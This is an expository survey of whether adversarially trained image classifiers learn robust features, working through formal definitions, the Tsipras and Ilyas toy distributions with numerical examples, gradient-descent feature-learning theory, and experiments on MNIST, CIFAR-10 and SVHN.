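# Do Adversarially Trained Models Learn Robust Features? Evidence from Toy Data and Natural Images

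## What is a robust feature, and what would show that one exists?

Adversarial training trains an image classifier, usually a neural network, on pictures that an attack has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The resulting classifiers are harder to fool with small changes than those trained on ordinary pictures. A common explanation is that images contain some clues to their label that a tiny change can erase and others, called robust features, that are harder to erase, and that adversarial training makes the model rely on the robust ones. A designer can put robust features into artificial data by hand, but researchers disagree about whether photographs contain them in a form that anyone can isolate.

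### Attacks, budgets and training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to produce such changes and used the altered images as training data, an early form of adversarial training.

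A norm measures the size of the change, and a budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest size an attacker may use. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses pixel values from 0 to 1. Its budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Changes within these budgets should not alter the true label.

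The norms allow quite different attacks, so a claim of robustness means very little without a stated norm and budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5. That l2 budget, however, would let an attacker change a single value by the full 0.5.

Standard training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss L on unmodified inputs, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside the average:

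min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

x is an image, y its correct label, δ a perturbation, S the set of perturbations within the budget, and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each image that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss were small on every input, no allowed perturbation could fool the model.

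Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Under l-infinity, every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. If the step leaves the allowed set, the attack projects the image back to the nearest point inside it, then repeats the process. Adversarial training runs this loop on each batch of images and updates the network on the resulting images.

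PGD is also used to test robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, because the attack may miss perturbations that cause errors. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss function. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant can therefore make the model look robust without changing any of its decisions.

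Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on images the model still classifies correctly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. Of the other two, FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and Square Attack only queries the model, without using gradients. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein rightly present it as a minimal test for new defences, because failing it shows that a model is not robust, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for that model.

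### The definitions

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the paper defines a feature as any function f from the input to a real number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A score for how furry the animal in a picture looks would count, and so would a weighted sum of pixel values that no human could interpret.

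A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the worst allowed δ separately for every input:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, which means the attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

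These definitions are the theory behind the common explanation. Standard training rewards any correlation with the label, fragile or not, so the model will use both kinds. Under the min-max objective, relying on a fragile correlation raises the loss because the inner attack reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore view adversarial training as preventing the classifier from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features.

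Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the attacker's budget, ε, which is the most the attacker can change the feature's value. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If cats and dogs are equally common, the feature's correlation with the label is 1 without an attack and 1 − ε under attack. At ε = 0.1 the worst-case correlation is 0.9, so the feature is robust. At ε = 1.5 the attacker can move a cat from +1 to −0.5 and a dog from −1 to +0.5, so the worst-case correlation is −0.5 and the same feature is non-robust.

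Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a rule for linear features, which are weighted sums of the input values. A feature's worst-case correlation equals its ordinary correlation minus ε, the size of the allowed perturbation, times a sensitivity, which measures how far a perturbation of size one can move the feature relative to its natural spread. Among equally sensitive features, the most weakly correlated therefore lose their worst-case correlation at the smallest ε. In an example from *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022), a noisy feature averages +μ for one class and −μ for the other, so an attacker who can change the feature by up to 2μ can swap the two averages. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe the result as an implicit threshold, set by the allowed perturbation, for how strong a correlation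 must be before a robust model can rely on it.

The definitions can classify a feature as useful and non-robust even when all of its predictive value comes from a robust feature. Goh pointed out that this can happen when a robust, useful feature is mixed with a fragile one that is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation of their findings. At the time of this exchange, in 2019, there was still no definition that excluded them.

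Some researchers define robust features differently. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which studies image corruptions such as fog and blur, defines a robust feature as an internal value of a network that a given corruption distorts only a little. The feature need not be useful or affect the prediction. By contrast, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the 2019 definitions to medical images with little change.

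### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

The claim that adversarially trained models use robust features in images can mean that such features exist in the data distribution, or that a trained model has learned them. It can also mean that a researcher can extract them into a dataset on which standard training yields a robust model, or that they stay reliable when real-world conditions change the image. Researchers often shift from one of these meanings to another, although each needs different evidence.

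When a designer has specified the data distribution, we can show that a robust feature exists by choosing a function, calculating its worst-case correlation with the label, and checking that the result is above zero. For photographs we have only a sample, not a formula for the distribution, but existence in the formal sense is still fairly easy to support. In a two-class problem with equally common classes, a classifier's output, +1 or −1, can serve as the feature. If the classifier stays correct under every allowed perturbation on a share A of inputs, its worst-case correlation is A − (1 − A), or 2A − 1. With A at 70%, this is 0.4. The correlation is positive whenever A is above one half, so any classifier whose true robust accuracy exceeds one half is a robust feature.

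Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they cannot prove that a network is robust. A strict demonstration needs a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer on a given input, but Croce and colleagues note that certificates often underestimate robustness by a wide margin. A larger reservation is that a feature found this way may be as complicated as the entire network, with nothing simple, visible or separable about it. Showing that a robust feature exists in this sense probably establishes less than most people mean when they say that images contain robust features.

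A feature may be present in the data without every model learning it. Engstrom and colleagues make this point about useful non-robust features, since some features might be learnable only by certain architectures, and the same caution applies to robust ones. The cleanest evidence comes from data whose robust and non-robust features are known in advance. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, builds inputs with 100 components, marks 30 as robust and 70 as non-robust before training, and afterwards checks which ones the network still represents. (The network's task is to reconstruct the input, which is quite different from classifying images.) *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), by Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li, analyzes mathematically how a network's weights come to correlate with features placed in structured data, and adds simulations.

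Natural images come without labels showing which features are robust. A model that switched to robust features during adversarial training should have high robust accuracy, but high robust accuracy can have other causes. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier and carry no useful pattern from the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates such "bugs" from examples that exploit non-robust features. Training that removed bugs would raise robust accuracy even if the model kept using the same features.

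In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start by assuming that a representation of images splits into a robust and a non-robust part. They then sort ImageNet pictures by whether a standard model and an adversarially trained one classify them correctly. They use the adversarially trained models as tools for analysis and do not treat any single one as ground truth. This caution is warranted because a disagreement between two models is mainly evidence about the models rather than the images.

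Testing whether robust features can be extracted requires an experiment. A researcher builds a "robust dataset" of training images meant to keep only what an adversarially trained model responds to, trains a new model on it in the standard way, and attacks that model on the original test images. The outcome depends on the strength of the attack and possibly on the training method, so one success with PGD and ordinary supervised training would not settle the question. A success that held up under further tests would also support the existence of robust features, since the new model would itself be a robust function. A failure would not refute their existence, because the rebuilding step might lose information, or robust and non-robust features might not be cleanly separable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports the second possibility, arguing that non-robust features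 rely on the same underlying patterns that more robust features capture.

Reliability under real-world changes such as fog, blur and sensor noise is a separate question, because these changes are usually visible and no attacker chooses them to do the most damage. The measure is plain accuracy on altered pictures, which Croce and colleagues average over corruption types and severity levels. They regard robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, so a feature could meet the formal definition at 8/255 and still be useless in fog.

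The main dispute is whether robust features can be extracted from real datasets. Ilyas and colleagues say that they separated robust from non-robust features in standard image datasets. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that robust features exist in toy models whose designers put them there, but find no evidence that real datasets contain extractable robust features that work across training methods.

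The two groups also measure different things. For Li and colleagues, a feature is a filter that turns one image into another. They train an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, on the filtered images, fit a simple linear classifier on top, and measure how well the combination withstands attack. They repeat this with four ways of training the encoder: supervised learning from labels, contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same picture), masked-image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing added noise). The filter's score is the worst of the four results. Robustness is therefore a property of the filter and the training procedure together. A filter that left every image untouched would preserve whatever robust features the images contain, but it would still score badly because standard training on ordinary images produces fragile classifiers.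 A low score is therefore evidence that training failed to extract robust information, but the filtered images may still contain it.

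## How are robust features built into toy data?

Much of the theory of robust features relies on two artificial ("toy") data distributions, one from 2018 and one from 2019, both simple enough to work through by hand.

### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* sets up a two-class problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has d + 1 coordinates:

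first coordinate = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

every other coordinate = ηy + noise

The noise is normally distributed with variance 1 and independent across coordinates. With p = 0.95, the first coordinate alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other d coordinates has a signal of size η, which the paper sets on the order of 1/√d, so each one alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance. Averaging all d of them keeps the signal at η but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d. A classifier that takes the sign of this average is right more than 99% of the time when η is at least 3/√d.

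Suppose an l-infinity attacker can change every coordinate by up to 2η. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak coordinate moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak coordinates look exactly as if they came from the other class. The same change moves the strong coordinate from 1 to 1 − 2η, which doesn't change its sign.

The paper's main theorem says that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy, against a budget of 2η or more, of at most

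p/(1 − p) · δ

This bound applies to every possible classifier, linear or not, even with unlimited training data. For p = 0.95, accuracy on attacked inputs can be at most 19 times the error rate on unmodified inputs. A classifier that is right on 99% of unmodified inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, and one that is right on 96% can be right on at most 76%. As standard accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy falls to zero.

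The proof depends on how a classifier behaves when the strong coordinate and the weak ones disagree. Let A be its error rate on unmodified inputs whose strong coordinate is right, and B its error rate on those whose strong coordinate is wrong. Its standard error is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ. Under attack the weak coordinates always point to the wrong class. With probability p the strong coordinate is still right, so the coordinates disagree as they do in the inputs that define B, but following the strong coordinate now gives the correct answer. The classifier follows it with probability B. With probability 1 − p the strong coordinate is wrong too, and the classifier is correct with probability A. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most pB + (1 − p)A. Since p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error.

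When the coordinates conflict, following the strong one gives the wrong answer on the 5% of unmodified inputs where it is wrong, but the right answer on 95% of attacked inputs. The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

### The first toy in numbers

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and an l-infinity budget of 0.06, the average of the weak coordinates has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average predicts the label with 99.87% accuracy. The attack shifts the mean to 0.03 in the opposite direction, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The attack can't move the strong coordinate closer to zero than 0.94, so that coordinate's accuracy stays at 95%.

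The formal definitions require each feature to have mean zero and variance one, so we rescale the features before checking them. The strong coordinate already meets this requirement. Its correlation with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the attacker can reduce this by 0.06. Rescaling a single weak coordinate changes almost nothing. The average of the weak coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.0316 over both classes together, so rescaling multiplies it, and any change the attacker makes to it, by about 32.

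| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation | Worst-case correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak coordinate | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The strong coordinate is robustly useful for any γ up to 0.84. The other two features are useful but non-robust, and the average predicts better than the strong coordinate when there is no attack. The factor of 32 is the sensitivity in Goh's rule for linear features; the strong coordinate has a sensitivity of 1.

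A classifier that weighted all the coordinates optimally for the full distribution would be about 99.95% accurate on unmodified inputs and about 0.6% accurate under this attack, where the theorem's upper bound is 1%. A classifier that used only the strong coordinate would have δ = 0.05, so its accuracy under attack could be at most 19 × 0.05 = 95%, and it reaches exactly that.

A second theorem in the paper describes what training finds for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a penalty for every point that is on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. The theorem requires a slightly stronger signal than our example has (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.04 here) and p no higher than 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss then gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. If the worst-case loss is minimised instead, standard and robust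 accuracy are both p for any budget below 1.

Under standard training, each unit of weight on a weak coordinate adds η to the margin on average, and the only drawback is added noise. Under adversarial training, the weight still adds η, but the attacker can subtract 2η or more. The best weight is then zero, so adversarial training drops all the weak coordinates and keeps the strong one.

The paper also tried this on real data, with a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, with an l-infinity budget of 0.2, the adversarially trained classifier scored 94% without an attack and 76% under attack, compared with 98% and 14% for the standard one. (Its test figures are 70% without an attack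 and 75% under attack, which can't both be right because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged.) Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training did. The toy data would lead us to expect this, but in both problems single input coordinates are already decent features.

### Two Gaussians and two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues built a toy dataset in which robustness is a matter of degree. Its two classes are Gaussian clouds of points centred at μ and −μ. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The Σ⁻¹ divides each direction by its variance, so a direction in which the clouds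 are narrow gets a large weight.

A classifier like this in effect measures distance in standard deviations, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. The attacker's l2 budget instead limits ordinary length. A step of length 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction with variance 1, but a full standard deviation in a direction with variance 0.01. The second step therefore affects the classifier far more, though both use the same amount of the budget. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial vulnerability in this toy setting is exactly this mismatch between the data's metric and the attacker's.

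Their first theorem makes the claim precise for an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the perturbation and has no fixed limit. The attack raises the loss of the ordinary maximum-likelihood model by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where I is the identity matrix, tr adds up the diagonal entries and d is the number of dimensions. A direction with variance v contributes (Cv/(Cv − 1))² − 1. With variances 1 and 0.01, and C = 200, the first direction adds about 0.01 to the loss and the second adds 3. If the same total variance were split equally between the two directions, the whole increase would be only 0.04. The theorem shows that an equal split is always the least vulnerable arrangement for a given total, and it is also the one in which the two metrics agree up to a constant.

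The theorem's "loss" measures how improbable the input looks, rather than how often the classifier is wrong. The best attack in the derivation pushes a point further from the centre of its own class, on whichever side it already lies, which may well be away from the other class. So the theorem describes a somewhat different kind of vulnerability from the one robust accuracy measures.

The second theorem describes what the learner ends up with if it trains against the attacker. It still learns the true centre μ, but its covariance becomes

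Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

The number λ shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. When λ is very large, the formula gives the true Σ. As λ falls, the learner overestimates the width of the clouds, and the overestimate is proportionally largest in the narrow directions.

Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.01, and λ = 10. The first variance becomes 0.5 + 0.1 + √0.35, or about 1.19, and the second becomes 0.005 + 0.1 + √0.001025, or about 0.137. The first grows by about a fifth, and the second grows nearly fourteenfold. Since the classifier divides by these variances, it now relies far less on the second direction.

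To turn this into accuracies we also need centres, which we put at (2, 0.2) and (−2, −0.2). Each centre is then two standard deviations from zero along each direction, so the two directions are equally useful, each with a correlation of 0.89 with the label. With λ = 10, the attacker's perturbations have a typical length of about 0.285. An l2 budget of that size lowers the first direction's correlation to 0.77 and the second's to −0.38, so only the first is robust.

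The standard classifier gets half of its average score from each direction. It is right 99.8% of the time without an attack and about 79% of the time under attack. The robustly trained classifier gets 8% of its average score from the second direction, and it is right 98.5% of the time without an attack and about 96% under attack.

In the first toy, adversarial training takes all the weight off the weak coordinates, but here the remaining 8% shows that the classifier still uses a non-robust direction, though much less. Ilyas and colleagues compare robust training in this toy to a prior, a built-in preference for features whose metric resembles the attacker's, which the learner balances against the data.

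A third theorem concerns the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the score fastest. Robust training can align the gradient more closely with the line joining the two centres. In our example, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from 79 to 35 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as a simple version of an effect already seen in image models, whose gradients look more meaningful after adversarial training.

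### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In both toy examples the robust classifier is less accurate on unmodified inputs, but Ilyas and colleagues note that robustness does not always reduce accuracy. They describe very similar distributions in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Many other classifiers are also perfectly accurate on these distributions, and training with any standard loss produces a fragile one that uses a predictive but non-robust coordinate. Robust training forces the classifier to ignore that coordinate, with no loss of accuracy.

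The trade-off in the first toy dataset can also be removed. It arises entirely because the designer made the robust feature wrong 5% of the time. If p = 1 instead, the strong coordinate is always right and the bound p/(1 − p) · δ no longer limits anything.

Later theory mostly looks for the conditions under which robustness and accuracy trade off. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) shows that robustness reduces accuracy whenever every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply somewhere. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds that when the loss is linear in the features, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and would disappear if they were removed. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*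 (2026) still uses Gaussian toy data, to study models that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. It proves that adversarial training lowers their standard accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case where accuracy is unchanged.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, divide the toy input into blocks. For each block, the designer sets how much the coordinates vary, how much they matter for the label, how far the attacker can shift them and how strongly training defends them. Only some directions can be defended without losing accuracy. With only one kind of block, every form of adversarial training performs the same once data are plentiful, so the choice of defence matters only if the toy has several kinds of feature.

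Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that the trade-off comes from the definition of an adversarial example. They observe that humans seem to be both accurate and robust at recognising images, and show that classifiers with both properties exist if the definition is changed slightly. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) explains that, under the changed definition, a perturbed input counts against a model only if the model's answer differs from both the original label and the correct label of the perturbed input.

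In the first toy dataset, the attack makes 10,000 weak coordinates look like the other class, so an ideal classifier unaware of the attack would nearly always switch its answer. Under the usual definition, this is a mistake because the original label stays fixed. If the correct label is instead whatever the ideal classifier answers, it is not a mistake. Keeping the label fixed is sensible for photographs, where a tiny change doesn't turn a cat into a dog, but in the toy dataset it is another of the designer's choices.

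### What the designer has fixed

The first toy dataset conveniently puts its robust signal in a coordinate of its own. If we rotate the input at random, every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since anyone who knew it could undo it, but the strong signal is now spread across 10,001 coordinates. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.06 can shift that signal by about 4.8 in total, and a shift of 1 is enough to flip it. The same attacker can still reverse the average of the weak signals, so neither is robust after the rotation. The robust information in a photograph need not line up with individual pixels either.

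Rotating the data preserves lengths, so it doesn't affect an l2 attacker. Ilyas and colleagues can therefore choose coordinates in which the true covariance is diagonal, meaning each direction varies independently of the others, and they restrict the learner to diagonal covariances. They also relax the attacker's limit slightly, so that it applies on average over the inputs. This becomes equivalent to a limit on every input as the number of dimensions grows.

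The designer also knows the signal sizes and has matched the attack to them. In our example, the budget of 0.06 is twice the weak signal and about a seventeenth of the strong one. With a budget of 0.02, the average of the weak coordinates would still be right 84% of the time, and with a budget above 1, the strong coordinate would fail too. Independent noise matters just as much. If all the weak coordinates shared the same noise, averaging 10,000 of them would be no better than using one, and the toy data would lose its accurate but fragile feature.

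Changing the norm that limits the attacker can swap the robust and non-robust features without changing the data. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, took the first toy and gave the attacker an l1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. With a budget of 2, the attacker can use it all on the strong coordinate and move it from +1 to −1. The weak coordinates add up to about 300 in our example, so shifting their sum by 2 has little effect, and the averaging classifier's accuracy stays at 99.86%. The worst-case correlation is now −1.1 for the strong coordinate and 0.94 for the average, which makes the average the robust feature.

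Tramèr and Boneh also prove that every classifier for this toy distribution has at least 50% error, averaged over an l-infinity attack of size 2η and an l1 attack of size 2. They prove a nearly as strong result for small rotations and shifts of an image-like grid, which can hide the strong coordinate among the weak ones. They caution that distributions this simple are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

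Finally, the theorems about training assume unlimited data, a learner that finds the exact minimum of its loss, and a model simple enough to analyse. The support vector machine in the first toy example in effect sets only two weights, one for the strong coordinate and one for the sum of the weak ones. The theorems don't guarantee that a neural network trained by gradient descent on a finite sample will learn a robust feature, even when the designer has built one into the data.

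## Do neural networks learn the robust features built into synthetic data?

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* analyzes how a small neural network trained by gradient descent learns from data with one robust and one non-robust feature per class. It concludes that standard training teaches the network mainly the non-robust features, while adversarial training leads it to learn the robust ones. Some theorists argue instead that adversarial training cleans up features the network has already learned, and others that it reduces the number of features the network stores.

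### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

Each input consists of P patches, like the small squares of a photograph, and each patch is a list of d numbers. Each class j has a robust feature u_j and a non-robust feature v_j, and every feature has a coordinate of its own. In an input of class y, a patch takes one of two forms:

robust patch = α·u_y + noise

non-robust patch = β·v_y + noise

The robust features' strength α is much larger than the non-robust features' strength β, but non-robust patches are so numerous that the sum of β³ over them far exceeds the sum of α³ over the robust patches. The paper compares the robust patches to a cat's ears, which fill only a small part of an image, and the non-robust ones to faint texture that looks like noise to a human. The l-infinity budget ε is larger than β but much smaller than α, so an attacker can erase a non-robust feature but only slightly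 weaken a robust one.

The network has two layers. Each class has a set of weight vectors, called filters, and the network multiplies each filter with every patch. An activation function sets negative results to zero. For positive results, it grows cubically at first and then linearly. A class's score is the sum of these values over every patch and all of the class's filters.

Such a network can fit the data with weights along only the robust features or only the non-robust features. Both solutions have close to zero loss on unmodified inputs, so the training process determines which one the network reaches.

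The paper's Theorem 4.3 shows that, when d is large enough, a network given standard training almost certainly classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, even when the robust features are deleted and only the non-robust ones remain. Under attack, it misclassifies nearly all inputs. The attack in the proof replaces the weak feature in every non-robust patch with the weak feature of another class. It requires no knowledge of the network, which may help explain why the same perturbation often fools several models.

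According to Theorem 4.4, the adversarially trained network classifies nearly all inputs correctly from the robust features alone and resists every perturbation within the budget.

### Why the weak feature wins first

During training, each filter for class i is approximately A·u_i + B·v_i, where A and B measure how much of each feature the filter has learned. Both start small and random. Because the activation is cubic near zero, each early step of standard training changes them roughly as follows:

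increase in A ∝ A² × (sum of α³ over the robust patches)

increase in B ∝ B² × (sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

Because of the squares, a small lead keeps growing. The paper's simulation uses one robust patch with α = 2 and 15 non-robust patches with β = 1, so the two sums are 8 and 15. If A and B start equal, A has only about doubled by the time B grows rapidly. The network can then predict the labels from the non-robust feature, so the loss gradient fades and A stays small. The robust feature is individually stronger and would have been enough to fit the labels, but the network learns little of it because it appears in only one patch.

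Adversarial training in the paper attacks each training input with a single gradient step, which removes more of a feature the more the network relies on it. While the weights are small, the attack does almost nothing and B grows as before. Once B is large enough, the attack erases the weak feature from the training inputs, and B stops growing. The attack can remove only a fraction of the strong feature, so A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B.

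The simulation followed this pattern. Under adversarial training, the network first reached perfect standard accuracy with zero robust accuracy. Around epoch 150, the non-robust weights began to change more slowly, and the robust weights and accuracy under PGD began to rise.

That rise in robust accuracy may be misleading. In the simulation, two inputs from different classes differ by at most about 2 in any coordinate, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 1.2. The attacker can therefore move both inputs to their midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. True robust accuracy can't exceed about 50% with these settings, so a higher PGD score would only mean that PGD had missed some perturbations.

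The proof of robustness appears to have a related gap, because it treats the number of patches as a constant and drops it, while the density assumption requires a great many patches. An attacker can write the wrong class's robust feature into every patch at strength ε. With α = 10, β = 1 and one robust patch, the assumption requires more than 1,000 non-robust patches. At ε = 1.1, the attacker can then add more than 1,100 units of evidence for the wrong class, while the right class keeps 8.9. A network that used only the robust features would fail. The attack used in training doesn't do this, because it only lowers the score of the right class. The explanation of which features the weights learn still seems to hold, but the claim of near-perfect robustness seems doubtful.

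### The same measurements on real images

Nobody knows the vectors u and v for photographs, so the paper gets its features from trained networks, using a method similar to that of Ilyas and colleagues. For each image, the method searches for a second image that produces the same internal representation in a reference network. The paper calls these second images "non-robust" if the reference network had standard training and "robust" if it had adversarial training. "Feature learning accuracy" is the share of these second images that another model classifies correctly.

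The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The l-infinity budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on "non-robust" images | Accuracy on "robust" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.56 | 0.04 | 88.11 | 44.61 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.41 | 94.43 | 39.49 | 69.19 |
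| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.74 | 0.00 | 91.79 | 61.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.28 | 45.13 | 10.88 | 67.88 |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.84 | 0.16 | 73.91 | 65.38 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.99 | 58.55 | 35.50 | 77.04 |

Accuracy changes in the direction the theory predicts, but unevenly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy on the "non-robust" images by 81 points, to about chance for ten classes, but raises accuracy on the "robust" images by less than 7 points. According to the theory, standard training barely learns the robust features, yet the standard CIFAR-10 model already classifies 61% of the "robust" images correctly. On CIFAR-10 at least, adversarial training seems mostly to remove the model's response to the "non-robust" images and only slightly to strengthen its response to the "robust" ones.

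Feature learning accuracy also can't establish that robust features exist independently of the networks. The "robust" images contain whatever an adversarially trained network responds to. If a second adversarially trained network classifies them well, the two networks agree, but they might agree for reasons unrelated to any robust feature in the photographs.

The paper's attack experiment has the same limitation. It altered pictures of cats until a reference network represented them like dogs, then ran a separate standard classifier on them. The classifier labeled 71% of the pictures "dog" when the reference network was standard, and 11% when the reference network was adversarially trained. Standard networks evidently share weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't show whether those weaknesses come from non-robust features in the data.

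### Cleaning up features instead of choosing among them

An earlier theory, which shares an author with the patch theory, describes adversarial training as a much smaller change. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that standard training already learns most of each robust feature but contaminates it. They use "feature" to mean the weight vector of a hidden-layer neuron.

Their inputs have the form x = Mz + noise. M is a dictionary of d perpendicular patterns, and z lists how much of each pattern the input contains. Only about k of the d entries in z are non-zero, with k much smaller than d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of z's entries, with weights of similar size. Unlike the features in the patch data, these patterns aren't divided into a robust half and a fragile half.

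After standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form:

w ≈ M_j + (k/d) × (weighted sum of all the other patterns)

The first term is a pure pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second a dense mixture because it contains a small amount of every other pattern in the dictionary.

If d = 10,000, k = 25, and the constants that the theorem leaves open are 1, each trace has size 0.0025. An ordinary input contains about 25 patterns with strength around 0.2 and random signs, so the mixture typically responds with 0.0025, compared with 0.2 for the pure pattern. A perturbation of l2 length 0.2 along the mixture produces a response of 0.05, twenty times the mixture's typical response to an ordinary input. Since many neurons carry a similar mixture, a single perturbation can push them all.

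The mixtures accumulate because each gradient step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all patterns is one such direction. Ordinary inputs barely activate the mixtures, so standard training does not remove them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the resulting network has near-perfect standard accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training removes the mixtures by supplying inputs that do activate them. The network then resists nearly all perturbations up to a certain l2 length, although the total change to the weights is small.

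Even when data contains robust patterns, some types of model can't use them robustly. For the same kind of data, they prove that no linear classifier can be robust, even when one separates the unmodified data perfectly. But a network with ReLU activations, which output zero below a threshold, can ignore the many small signals that a dense perturbation creates.

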